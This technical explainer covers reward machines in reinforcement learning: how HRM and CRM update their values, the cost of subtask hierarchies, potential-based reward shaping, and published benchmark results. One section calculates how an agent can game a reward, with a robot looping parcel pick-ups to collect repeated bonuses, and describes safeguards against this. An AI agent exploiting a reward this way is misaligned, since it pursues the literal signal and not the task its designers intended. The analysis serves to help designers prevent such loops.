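2. Choose an action with the running option's own table, again with occasional random actions.
3. Take the action, observe s′, and compute the machine's reward and next state u′.
4. Update every option in the machine, including those that start in other nodes.
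5. If u′ differs from u, or if s′ is terminal, stop the running option and update H.
6. Continue from s′ and u′ until the episode ends.

The option update is ordinary Q-learning with the option's own reward R:

Q[u→v](s, a) ← Q[u→v](s, a) + α ( R + γ max Q[u→v](s′, a′) − Q[u→v](s, a) )

The update omits the future term, γ max Q[u→v](s′, a′), if s′ is terminal or if the step would have moved the machine out of u, the option's starting node. This node may differ from the agent's real machine state. The paper's pseudocode compares the next node with the real machine state instead, which looks like a misprint. Under that test, an agent carrying nothing could never pass values back through the table for delivering both items, because the delivery option's node, u₃, always differs from the real one, u₀. The code in *rm_environment.py* uses the option's own node.

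The high-level update happens only when an option ends. If the option started at s₀, lasted k steps and collected the machine rewards r₁ to rₖ, the update is:

H(s₀, u, v) ← H(s₀, u, v) + α ( r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max H(s′, u′, v′) − H(s₀, u, v) )

The maximum is over the options v′ available in the new machine state, and this future term drops out if the episode is over. The bonuses r⁺ and r⁻ do not appear, so the high-level policy learns from the task's real reward. The discount γᵏ gives a slow option a lower value than a fast one that leads to the same place. This is the Q-learning update for options given by Sutton and colleagues, and it updates the option's value in the state where the agent chose it. The HRM pseudocode uses the latest s here, which would instead update the value in the last cell before the option ended.

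Suppose the agent starts three moves from the coffee, the mail is four moves from the coffee, and the office is three moves from the mail. The options already follow this route, every entry in H starts at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first run, the entry for choosing delivery at the mail cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. On the second, the entry for choosing mail at the coffee cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.405 ≈ 0.133. On the third, the entry for choosing coffee at the start rises to about 0.048. The cross-product baseline would need ten runs along the same ten-step route before its estimate for the first move rose above 0.

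This comparison leaves out the time the options need to learn the route. While they learn, the target values for the high-level table keep changing. Q-learning over a fixed set of options converges to the best policy that uses only those options. HRM updates its options throughout training, so this result applies only once they stop changing.

The two levels can use different learning algorithms. In the HalfCheetah tasks, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the options with DDPG and the high-level policy with DQN, because the high-level policy picks an arrow from a short list. In the water world, both levels used a form of DQN. The options shared one network, the same size as CRM's, which took a code for the option as an extra input. The high-level network was smaller, with 2 layers of 256 units.

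### One step through nine options

In an example from the coffee-and-mail task, every option estimate is 0, α = 0.5, r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0. The agent, carrying nothing, steps left from (4, 6) onto the coffee cell at (3, 6). The labelling function returns "coffee", and HRM computes the effect that event would have had from each option's starting node.

| Option | Subtask | Node after the step | Option reward | Subtask ends? | New estimate |
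|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₁ | coffee first | u₁ | 0 + 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| u₀ → u₂ | mail first | u₁ | 0 + 0 | yes | 0 |
| u₀ → u₀ | self-loop | u₁ | 0 | yes | 0 |
| u₁ → u₃ | mail after coffee | u₁ | 0 | no | 0 |
| u₁ → u₁ | self-loop | u₁ | 0 | no | 0 |
| u₂ → u₃ | coffee after mail | u₃ | 0 + 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| u₂ → u₂ | self-loop | u₃ | 0 | yes | 0 |
| u₃ → terminal | deliver both | u₃ | 0 | no | 0 |
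| u₃ → u₃ | self-loop | u₃ | 0 | no | 0 |

The step improves both coffee options, although the agent has never carried mail. If the agent later walks into (4, 6) from a neighbouring cell, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, in both options. Sutton and colleagues had already proposed learning about many options from the same fragment of experience. HRM can also update options that the agent could not have started at that moment, because the machine gives the outcome for every node.

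The two mail options learn different policies. For "mail first", stepping on the coffee cell moves the machine to u₁, which ends the subtask without a bonus, so this option learns to go around the cell if there is another way to the mail. "Mail after coffee" can cross the same cell, since picking up coffee again changes nothing.

HRM uses counterfactual experience only to train the options. It updates the high-level table only for the option the agent actually ran, and does so once, when that option ends. In the example, the agent learns how to fetch coffee while carrying mail, but not whether collecting the mail first is a good plan.

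The released code also skips some impossible combinations. After each step, it lists the nodes the machine could be in, given the events that just occurred. After "coffee", only u₁ and u₃ are possible, so the next step updates only the options that start there. The check uses only the latest step's events, so once the agent moves to an empty cell, all four working nodes count as possible again. The same file applies this filter to CRM.

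### The options the authors removed

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained only some of the machine's options. They removed all the self-loops and the options that aim for bad terminal nodes, such as the option for breaking a decoration. The nine-option machine above has no arrows for decorations, but the version in the experiments forbids breaking them, which adds one arrow to a bad terminal node from each of the four working nodes. Pruning leaves the agent with the five useful options.

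They removed the self-loops, reasoning that no optimal high-level policy in their environments would need one. This depends on the environment as well as the machine, since staying in a node could be worthwhile if the machine gave reward for it or if the agent had to wait for a door to open. Self-loop options are also awkward to keep because they have the same stopping rule as the others. Once the agent picks one, that option runs until an event moves the machine to another node or the episode ends.

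Self-loop options do not always learn to stay in their state. In u₃, entering the office earns a reward of 1, and the self-loop option u₃ → u₃ receives it because the option gets every reward the machine gives. With no penalty for leaving u₃, the option learns to deliver the coffee and mail, just as u₃ → terminal does.

Removing the bad terminal nodes takes less outside knowledge. The diagram shows that a broken decoration ends the task with a reward of 0, so a program could find the arrows to these nodes itself. Pruning them is safe in the office environment, where no reward is negative. It might not be safe if every step gave a negative reward and the agent couldn't reach the office, since ending the episode quickly would then be the best policy. Pruning also doesn't stop the agent from breaking decorations, so the remaining options still have to learn to avoid them.

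### Options per event, and QRM

In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues used hierarchical learning only as a baseline for QRM. They defined one option per event, which stopped when that event occurred. The office has eight events, so there were eight policies, such as one for reaching coffee and one for reaching A, and every task shared them. Where a task also required the agent to avoid something, the researchers themselves had to build that into the options.

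This baseline could choose any event at any time, so it might try going to C at the start of the patrol from A to D. A second baseline used the reward machine to remove options that could not lead to reward, leaving only "go to A" at that point. Both baselines trained their options in parallel with off-policy learning, as HRM does. The main difference is that HRM reads its list of options from the machine. Its stopping rule also specifies which events would spoil each option's subtask.

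This approach duplicates some policies. With one option per event, a single policy for reaching coffee would be enough, whereas HRM learns one for the coffee task and two for the coffee-and-mail task. Across the four office tasks in the experiments, HRM has 13 options after pruning, compared with eight events. The extra policies help when the right route depends on the task or on what the agent is carrying, and are redundant otherwise.

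QRM also splits the task, but by machine state rather than by transition. Its value estimates for fetching coffee include the value of the delivery that follows, so they depend on how far the coffee station is from the office. The estimates for an HRM option include its bonus but no value for what comes next. QRM also makes a new choice at every step, while HRM follows an option until the machine changes state. Sutton and colleagues had suggested interrupting an option whenever switching looks better than continuing, but HRM does not do this.

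Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that hierarchical methods can rule out the best policy because their subtasks are defined separately from the reward. In QRM, the same machine divides the task and defines the reward, so QRM rules out no policies and keeps its convergence guarantee. HRM takes its subtasks from the same machine but loses that guarantee, because each option is trained without regard to what happens after its own arrow. For example, HRM may always fetch coffee from the nearest station, even when using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

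Ignoring the later stages also gives HRM an advantage early in training. When a QRM or CRM agent first reaches the coffee, its estimates for u₀ improve only if some value from the office has already spread back to the coffee cell. HRM's coffee option gets its bonus immediately, so it can start learning the route before the agent has made a delivery.

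## Shortcuts that subgoals and progress bonuses encourage

HRM's coffee option favours the nearest station because discounting makes a sooner bonus worth more. A small example shows how much this can cost.

Suppose the building has two coffee stations. The near one is 3 steps from the agent and then 10 from the office. The far one is 5 steps from the agent and then 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9, a bonus r⁺ of 1 for the coffee and a reward of 1 for the delivery, the values at the start are:

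| Station | Steps to coffee | Steps from coffee to office | Value to the option | Value to the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The option goes to the near station, since 0.81 is more than 0.66. The whole trip then takes 13 steps instead of 9, and is worth 0.28 instead of 0.43. More training doesn't help, because the option's policy is already the best one for its own reward, and neither does raising r⁺ to 10, because both option values go up tenfold. HRM's high-level table correctly learns that fetching coffee is worth 0.28 at the start, but HRM can't choose a better option because u₀ has only one useful one.

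CRM learns the route through the far station from the same machine. In u₁, the best move is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the near station and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the far one. The step onto either station earns 0, but CRM adds 0.9 times the value of what comes next. That step is therefore worth 0.35 at the near station and 0.66 at the far one. Discounting these back to the start gives 0.28 and 0.43, the values for the whole task. The methods differ here only in that HRM's option update drops the future value when the machine leaves u₀, while CRM's update keeps it. CRM still has to explore enough to find both stations.

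### Two standards for a hierarchy of subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) defined two standards that separate these outcomes. In MAXQ, a programmer splits a task into nested subtasks. Each subtask has a stopping rule and a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that depends on where the subtask ends and is used only in training.

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of all the policies that are consistent with the hierarchy.
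- A *recursively optimal* policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Hierarchically optimal and recursively optimal policies can both fall short of the best policy overall, because the hierarchy may exclude that policy. In the coffee example, the hierarchy excludes nothing useful, since an option that walks to the far station is still a valid coffee option. The hierarchically optimal policy is therefore worth 0.43, but HRM learns the recursively optimal policy, which is worth 0.28.

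In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 for each move. The subtask "leave the room" has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors. From cells closer to the lower door, the robot leaves that way, even though the goal is 6 moves from the lower door and only 2 from the upper one.

The problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, and Dietterich suggests this is why earlier researchers had not noticed it. Getting coffee in an office with a single coffee station meets this condition. But a state includes everything the agent observes, so a robot that reaches the same spot at two different speeds has ended in two different states. This is why HRM's simulated runner overshoots its turning points.

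Dietterich accepted the weaker standard in return for reusable subtasks. In a taxi task, the agent can use one routine for driving to a given place both to pick up the passenger and to drop them off, and the routine can ignore whether anyone is in the car. This works only because the routine's reward doesn't depend on what happens after it ends. Tabular HRM benefits less from reuse because its arrows don't share coffee options.

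### The cost of committing to a subtask

A hierarchical agent can lose reward even when its subtask policies are good, because it sticks with a subtask after circumstances change. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides this loss into two parts. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from finishing each chosen subtask instead of choosing again at every step. *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from having trained the high-level policy on the assumption that it would finish each subtask.

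Their example is a corridor that runs around a rectangular block. Each move costs 1, and every subtask is to reach a cell exactly five moves away, so the agent always has two subtasks to choose from. The goal is 12 moves away by the left route and 14 by the right. Each route has a corner with a surprise:

- On the left, entering the first corner has a 50% chance of carrying the agent two cells further along.
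- On the right, entering the first corner, one move from the start, has a 50% chance of carrying the agent to the next corner, five moves from the goal.

Liu and Jing train one high-level policy for each way of running subtasks, then run both policies both ways. The expected returns are:

| High-level policy | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
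| Trained to choose again every step | −14 | −8 |

The policy trained to finish subtasks goes left, and its first target is the cell just past the corner. A lucky jump takes the agent one cell beyond that target. If the agent has to finish the subtask, it steps back to the target and loses the benefit of the jump, so the trip takes 12 moves with or without one. If it can choose again after the jump, it carries on and arrives in 10 moves. Half the trips include a jump, so choosing again lowers the average to 11.

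The policy trained to choose again goes right. If the agent doesn't jump across when it first enters the corner, it steps out and back in until it does, and each retry takes two moves. It needs 8 moves on average, with one to reach the corner, two for retries and five to finish. An agent that had to finish its subtasks would walk back from every jump and need 14 moves, so training under that rule would never lead it to go right. Execution suboptimality accounts for 1 of the 4 lost moves, and policy suboptimality for the other 3.

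HRM can suffer both losses because it never interrupts an option and trains its high-level policy on that basis. But it commits to an option only until the machine state changes. The losses also require more than one useful option, so they don't occur in the coffee task, where each working node has just one. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent heading for the mail might slip on a wet floor and land beside the coffee. HRM would continue to the mail even if getting the coffee first had become the better plan.

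The rewards HRM gives its options cause a third loss, which Liu and Jing's comparison doesn't measure because it holds the subtask policies fixed. In their framework, each subtask has an exit reward, which can be the final state's value to the level above for ordinary options, or zero for goal-reaching subtasks. HRM uses a fixed bonus that is the same at every coffee station. The coffee example has no choice of options and no random moves, so this third loss accounts for the whole gap between 0.43 and 0.28.

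### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to train as before but let the trained agent choose its option again at every step. Liu and Jing tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a target. Its success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% with random disturbances, but only from 91.7% to 94.0% without them, where plans go wrong less often. The repair removes only the execution loss. It also needs high-level values for every state the agent might pass through, and Dietterich warns that learning these takes extra exploration, computation and memory. Tabular HRM doesn't learn all these values, because it updates its high-level table only in states where an option began.

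Removing the policy loss requires changing the training. Liu and Jing's one-stage method still finishes each subtask while collecting experience, but trains the high-level values as if the agent could choose again at every step. In a four-room grid with four options and slippery floors, this cut the average trip from 41.8 steps to 16.5. Both agents chose again at every step during the test, so the improvement came from the training, although the results for the 41.8-step agent varied widely between runs. The drawback is that the agent behaves differently while collecting data than it will later.

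A two-stage version trains the options first, freezes them and then retrains the level above. It reached 34.0 steps in the same grid. Someone has to decide when to freeze the options, and the retrained level may send the agent to places where the frozen options had little training. Agents that chose a subtask again at every step from the start of training did worse than either version, because sticking with a subtask helps an untrained agent explore. In hierarchies with more than two levels, choosing again from the top can lower the return when the lower subtasks have their own rewards.

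None of these changes sends the coffee option to the right station, because the option's reward would have to reflect the value of each exit. Dietterich points out that pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 at the two doors would make the robot's recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal as well, but these numbers aren't known until the rest of the task has been solved. Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 to guess them, solve the subtasks, correct the guesses and repeat. Dietterich reports that this converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but that it may take as long as solving the whole task without the hierarchy.

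For the coffee option, the right exit values are those of the two stations in u₁, 0.39 and 0.73. An option trained with these values instead of the bonus would choose the far station. But CRM learns these same values, so the option would duplicate CRM's estimates for u₀ and lose the immediate bonus that lets HRM learn faster at first.

*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) proposes a way to reduce the storage needed for exit values. The higher-level routine passes the subtask a value function over exit states, which needs to cover only the variables that the subtask can affect and that matter to the higher level. In the taxi task, the fuel level might matter afterwards, while the colour of the passenger's coat would not. This reduces storage only slightly for the coffee option, because the variable that matters is the agent's position,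 which makes up nearly all of the environment state.

A designer can also repair the machine by hand, so that the two stations trigger different events and lead to different nodes. HRM then trains one option for each, and the high-level policy can compare 0.28 with 0.43. Each such distinction adds a node and its arrows, and the designer has to know in advance which distinctions matter.

Other researchers train each option to account for later subgoals. Xu and Fekri (2022), in *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, use a grid where the agent has to collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe, and loses 0.1 for every move. A short-sighted option can take the nearer piece of wood, which makes the whole trip longer, and makes the task impossible if the episode is limited to 12 steps. Their options take the remaining sequence of subgoals as an input and learn from the rewards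 for completing it. This requires a second value function to estimate the return from a whole sequence of subgoals, and hindsight replay to produce enough successful sequences to train that function. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that Xu and Fekri's approach handles only a small fragment of LTL.

The most direct fix is to give a single policy the whole remaining task as input. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests this in a small environment with two rooms. Both contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A policy trained only to reach blue solves half the tasks, because it picks a room without regard to the second colour, while a policy that receives the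 remaining formula solves all of them. HRM would also fail here, even with a separate blue option for each task, since both options would head for the nearest blue square.

Vaezipoor and colleagues expected a policy that reads a whole formula to perform worse on new instructions than one that pursues a single subgoal, because it is harder to learn. They did not see worse performance in their experiments. Later systems for following LTL instructions still have to deal with the problem that completing subtasks one at a time can give poor solutions. *DeepLTL* (2024), for example, addresses it by planning over whole sequences of conditions to reach and avoid.

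### Rewarding progress with a potential

Reward shaping also gives an agent early feedback, by adding rewards for progress to the task's own reward. Potential-based shaping, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically from a simple reward machine.

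They treat the machine as a small decision problem of its own, in which the agent can make any combination of events happen in a single step. Value iteration then finds the value v(u) of each node. It starts every value at 0 and repeatedly applies

v(u) ← max over event sets σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes. In the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, delivery gives u₁ a value of 1. One step earlier, u₀ has a value of 0.9. Terminal nodes stay at 0. The calculation needs no experience, but it also leaves out all distances, since the diagram has no information about where the coffee is.

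The potential is Φ(u) = −v(u), so it is −0.9 in u₀, −1 in u₁ and 0 at the end. The added rewards follow:

| Step | Machine's reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀, without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| Stay in u₁, with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
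| Break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the higher rate with coffee, 0.1 per step against 0.09 without it, as the incentive to collect it. The last two rows look alarming because an agent that immediately breaks a decoration gets nearly as much reward as it would for a successful delivery without shaping.

The best policy stays the same because the added rewards cancel over an episode. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials along the way. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

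(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next bracket, with a minus sign and the same power of γ. Only the two ends survive, leaving γᵀΦ(end) − Φ₀ for an episode of T steps. Since Φ(end) is 0, every episode that starts in u₀ receives exactly 0.9 in added reward:

| Episode | Added reward, discounted | Task reward, discounted | Total |
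|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration on step 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration on step 3 | 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wanders forever without coffee | 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Picks up coffee on step 1, delivers on step 4 | 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.629 |

Breaking a decoration brings forward a sum the agent would have received anyway. Success is still worth 0.729 more than failure, as it was without shaping.

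The guarantee applies to the best policy, but not to what the agent does while learning. If all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5, the first broken decoration raises its estimate to 0.45, while an ordinary step without coffee raises its estimate to only 0.045. For a while, breaking decorations looks like the best plan. The starting value of 2 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their grid experiments prevents this, because a broken decoration then lowers the estimate to 1.45, while an ordinary step lowers it only to 1.945. A potential of +v(u) would also leave the best policy unchanged, but it would reverse the signs, giving a penalty of 0.09 or 0.1 for each step of waiting and 0.9 or 1 for a broken decoration.

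Giving the broken-decoration node a worse potential than the delivery node would undo the cancellation. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Suppose the failure node had a potential of −1, and the only way to deliver coffee was a four-step route with a 60% chance of breaking a decoration on the last step. Without shaping, trying is worth 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.29 and staying put is worth 0, so the agent should try. The leftover potential would subtract 0.6 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.39 from the value of trying, making staying put the better policy.

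The same applies when the environment ends an episode before the machine does. If a robot falls down the stairs while the machine is in u₀, the program must use a potential of 0 for the last step instead of −0.9. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up this condition to speed up learning and relies on a separate part of its procedure to recover the best policy. Zero potential at the end remains the standard requirement, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

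### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Designers often reward progress more simply, by adding a bonus to a transition in the machine. This is safe if the agent can take that transition only once. If the transition is part of a loop, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly and earn more than it would by completing the task.

Take a delivery robot whose machine moves from "empty" to "carrying" when it picks up a parcel, and back to "empty" when it drops the parcel. Delivering the parcel ends the task with a reward of 1. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each pick-up. With γ = 0.9, the robot can do one of two things:

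- It can pick up the parcel on step 1 and deliver it on step 10, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.49.
- It can pick up the parcel on step 1, drop it on step 2, pick it up again on step 3 and continue forever, which is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.53.

Looping yields a higher return than delivering, and would do so with any bonus above about 0.091. If delivery took until step 20, a bonus of 0.032 would be enough to make looping better. A bonus that was harmless in a small test building can therefore cause looping in a larger one.

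CRM does not prevent the loop, because it is proven to converge to the best policy for the machine's reward, and here that policy is the loop. Counterfactual experience may even help the agent find it sooner. HRM's bonus r⁺ is less likely to cause this problem, because the high-level policy never receives it. With no bonus on the machine's transition, that policy would learn that picking up and dropping a parcel earns nothing. If the designer writes the 0.1 bonus into the machine, HRM's high-level policy has the same incentive to loop as CRM's policy.

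A potential removes the incentive to repeat pick-ups and drops. If "carrying" has a potential of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, and "empty" and the end of the task have a potential of 0, a pick-up still earns 0.1 immediately, but a drop now earns −0.111. Discounted by one step, that penalty is exactly 0.1, which cancels the reward for the pick-up. The full delivery is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, the same as without a bonus.

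*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and distinguishes flawed reward signals from flaws in the environment. The parcel loop has a flawed reward signal, because every event is real and the machine gives the rewards its designer specified. An agent that triggers a faulty detector without picking anything up is a different problem. There appears to be no documented case of an agent repeating a loop to collect a reward machine's bonuses, so the evidence for the risk comes only from calculating the rewards. The standard benchmark tasks would rarely reveal it, since most give reward only on completion.

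*ARM-FM* (2025), a system in which AI models write reward machines, guards against this by instructing a model that reviews the drafts to check that steps backward earn zero or a penalty, and that the sizes of the rewards "do not allow for reward hacking". The parcel machine would pass the first check, because a drop already earns zero. The drop would need a penalty of at least 0.111 to make the loop worthless at any distance from the goal.

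Badly chosen subgoals can cause endless loops even when no arrow carries a bonus. Dietterich found it easy to make such mistakes when setting up MAXQ experiments, and gives an example with the two-door robot. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room. Its subtask there is to leave, so it moves between the two rooms forever. Counting only the goal as success for the second room fixes this, but Dietterich warns that such errors are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

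## How much faster agents learn, and at what computing cost

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues used three environments to compare QRM with the cross-product baseline and with two hierarchical learners that had one option per event. In 2022, they reran those environments with CRM and HRM and added HalfCheetah, a simulated runner.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs in 2018 | Training steps shown in 2018 | Runs in 2022 |
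|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 | 30 | 50,000 | 60 |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 3 on each of 10 maps | 1 million | 6 on each of 10 maps |
| Water world | 10 | on 10 maps | 2 million | 2 on each of 10 maps |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | none | none | 20 per task |

### The grids and the water world

The 2018 agents practised all the tasks in an environment. The researchers paused the learning to test the agent on each task every 100 steps in the grids and every 1,000 steps in the water world.

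In the office, QRM learned optimal policies for all four tasks within the 50,000 steps. Q-learning had not done so by then, and the hierarchical learners levelled off below the optimum. QRM also outperformed all three other methods in the Minecraft-like grid, where the agent collects wood, iron and grass and makes things from them. It did so again in the water world, where neural networks replace the tables and no theorem guarantees that QRM will do better.

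The 2018 design favoured QRM in one respect. QRM updated its estimates for every task on every step, while the Q-learning baseline learned each task separately and improved its estimates for a delivery only during episodes of that delivery. Some of QRM's lead therefore came from sharing experience between tasks rather than between the nodes of one machine.

In their 2022 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained some agents on all four office tasks and others only on the hardest, delivering both coffee and mail. CRM beat the baseline in both settings, but by less on the single task. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on a worse policy.

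The gap was much wider in the Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are rarer. Its longest task, getting a gem, takes five stages: get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed and use the axe. The authors call Q-learning alone "hopeless" there. In the water world, CRM ended with the best policies, both on the ten tasks together and on a single task of touching a red, a green and a blue ball in strict order.

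Both papers report learning curves but not the number of steps saved. That number would be hard to define because the baseline sometimes never reached the performance level needed for a comparison. This happened in the 2018 office runs and on the first HalfCheetah task, where the baseline fell much further short.

### Laps and a chain of subgoals

In HalfCheetah, the agent chooses at each step how much force to apply to each of six joints. In the first task, the shuttle between A and B, an episode lasts 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged about nine laps per episode and HRM about six, both using DDPG to control the joints. DDPG on the cross-product, without CRM or HRM, was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

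DDPG struggles because the agent has to finish a lap by chance before it receives any reward for one. Until then, its only signal is the small penalty for force, which favours standing still. CRM relies less on chance because it can learn from the reward for a lap before the agent has completed one.

HRM completes fewer laps than CRM because its runner reaches A or B at full speed and carries on for a few steps before it can stop and turn round. CRM's runner learns to slow down before the turning point.

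Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task, in which the agent moves through a chain of points to F, to suit HRM and be hard for CRM. HRM did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. DDPG with CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs, but was unreliable.

These results suggest two questions to ask about a new task. The first is whether the agent, while working on one stage, often does something that would earn reward in another. This happens on the shuttle but not on the way to F. The second is whether finishing each stage as fast as possible is also the best way to finish the whole task. This is nearly true on the way to F, where the runner never has to turn, but not on the shuttle.

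Coffee delivery in an office with a single coffee station passes both tests, so either method should do well there. The researchers chose the two HalfCheetah tasks as extreme cases to show the difference, so we can't infer from them which kind is more common in practice.

### How the score changes HRM's loss

The size of HRM's shortfall depends on how performance is scored. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues used normalised discounted reward, which is the agent's discounted reward divided by the best achievable. In 2022 they switched to average reward per step, normalised the same way, and explained why with an example. Suppose the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and HRM takes 104. HRM then scores 100/104, or 0.96, on reward per step, but only γ⁴ on discounted reward, which is 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 0.41 for γ = 0.8.

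A discounted score depends on the number of extra steps and reward per step depends on their proportion, so the two measures agree much better on short tasks. In the earlier building with two coffee stations, HRM again takes four extra steps, 13 instead of 9, and scores 0.66 on discounted reward and 0.69 (9/13) on reward per step.

The discounted score measures what the agents were learning to maximise. But the 2018 plots used γ = 0.9, so a 4% delay in delivering coffee could show up as the loss of a third of the reward, even though the person waiting would hardly notice it. The hierarchical learners in those plots may have been much closer to optimal behaviour than they look.

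### Where reward shaping helped and where it hurt

The 2022 experiments also tested each method with the automatic potential-based shaping described earlier. In the two grids, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but did not help HRM, and in the office it made HRM worse. In the water world, it lowered the performance of every method on the ten tasks together.

Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why shaping hurt HRM. If the coffee option's reward includes the shaping terms, one possible reason is that shaping brings the values of fetching the coffee and wandering forever closer together. The option stops at u₁, where the potential is −1, but the guarantee for shaping requires a potential of 0 at the end. Without shaping, fetching the coffee on the third step has a value of 0.81 for the option, and wandering forever has a value of 0. With shaping, wandering earns a reward of 0.09 per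 step, so the values become 0.98 and 0.9. Fetching the coffee is still better, but its advantage is a tenth of what it was, so the agent needs much more accurate estimates to tell which is better.

The researchers also found that shaping could slightly help HRM with some combinations of the bonus r⁺ and the starting estimates. A larger bonus would restore some of the advantage, so this is consistent with the explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it.

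### Running times

CRM and HRM save steps in the environment by doing more calculation after each one. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times, here without shaping:

| Environment | Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office | 4 tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like | 1 task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
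| Minecraft-like | 10 tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world | 1 task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world | 10 tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah | shuttle | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah | chain to F | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

The running times on the office tasks follow almost directly from the number of table entries each method updates per step. The four tasks have 12 working nodes between them, and CRM took 11 times as long as the baseline. They have 13 options after pruning, and HRM took 13 times as long. On the single task, which has four working nodes and five useful options, CRM took about 5 times as long as the baseline and HRM about 6 times.

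Running times differ with neural networks because a graphics processor handles a batch of transitions in parallel. On the single water-world task, CRM added only about 10% to the running time. With ten tasks, it took more than seven times as long as the baseline, since each step then produces synthetic transitions for every node of every task. The order is partly reversed on HalfCheetah, where HRM was the fastest method on both tasks, though the paper does not explain why.

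Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how long each step takes. At ten actions per second, a physical robot needs about 28 hours for a million steps, so an extra hour of computing would be worthwhile if it halved that time. In a fast simulator, steps take almost no time, and a user might care only about total running time. Even then, a shorter run is no use if the agent hasn't learned the task by the end, as happened with DDPG on the shuttle.

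### Do larger batches explain the gain?

In the water world, the baseline trained its network on 32 stored transitions after every step, while CRM trained on 32 times the number of machine states. The smallest possible machines for the ten tasks have 77 working states in total, which would make a CRM batch 2,464 transitions. This weakens the comparison, because a learner that trains on so much more data per step might improve faster even if the data contained nothing new.

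The 2022 experiments don't show how much of CRM's gain comes from the content of the synthetic transitions and how much from their number. The obvious control, which they omit, is a baseline that trains on equally large batches of real transitions or, in the tabular experiments, replays stored transitions until it has made as many updates as CRM.

Some of the gain can't come from repetition, though. Before an agent in the office first delivers coffee, all its real transitions have a reward of 0. If its value estimates also start at 0, repeating updates on those transitions leaves every estimate at 0. CRM can learn part of the route from the coffee to the office before that first delivery.

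Repetition becomes useful after the first real delivery, because it would then pass the reward back along the route much faster than one update per step. From then on, a matched baseline would probably close some of the gap.

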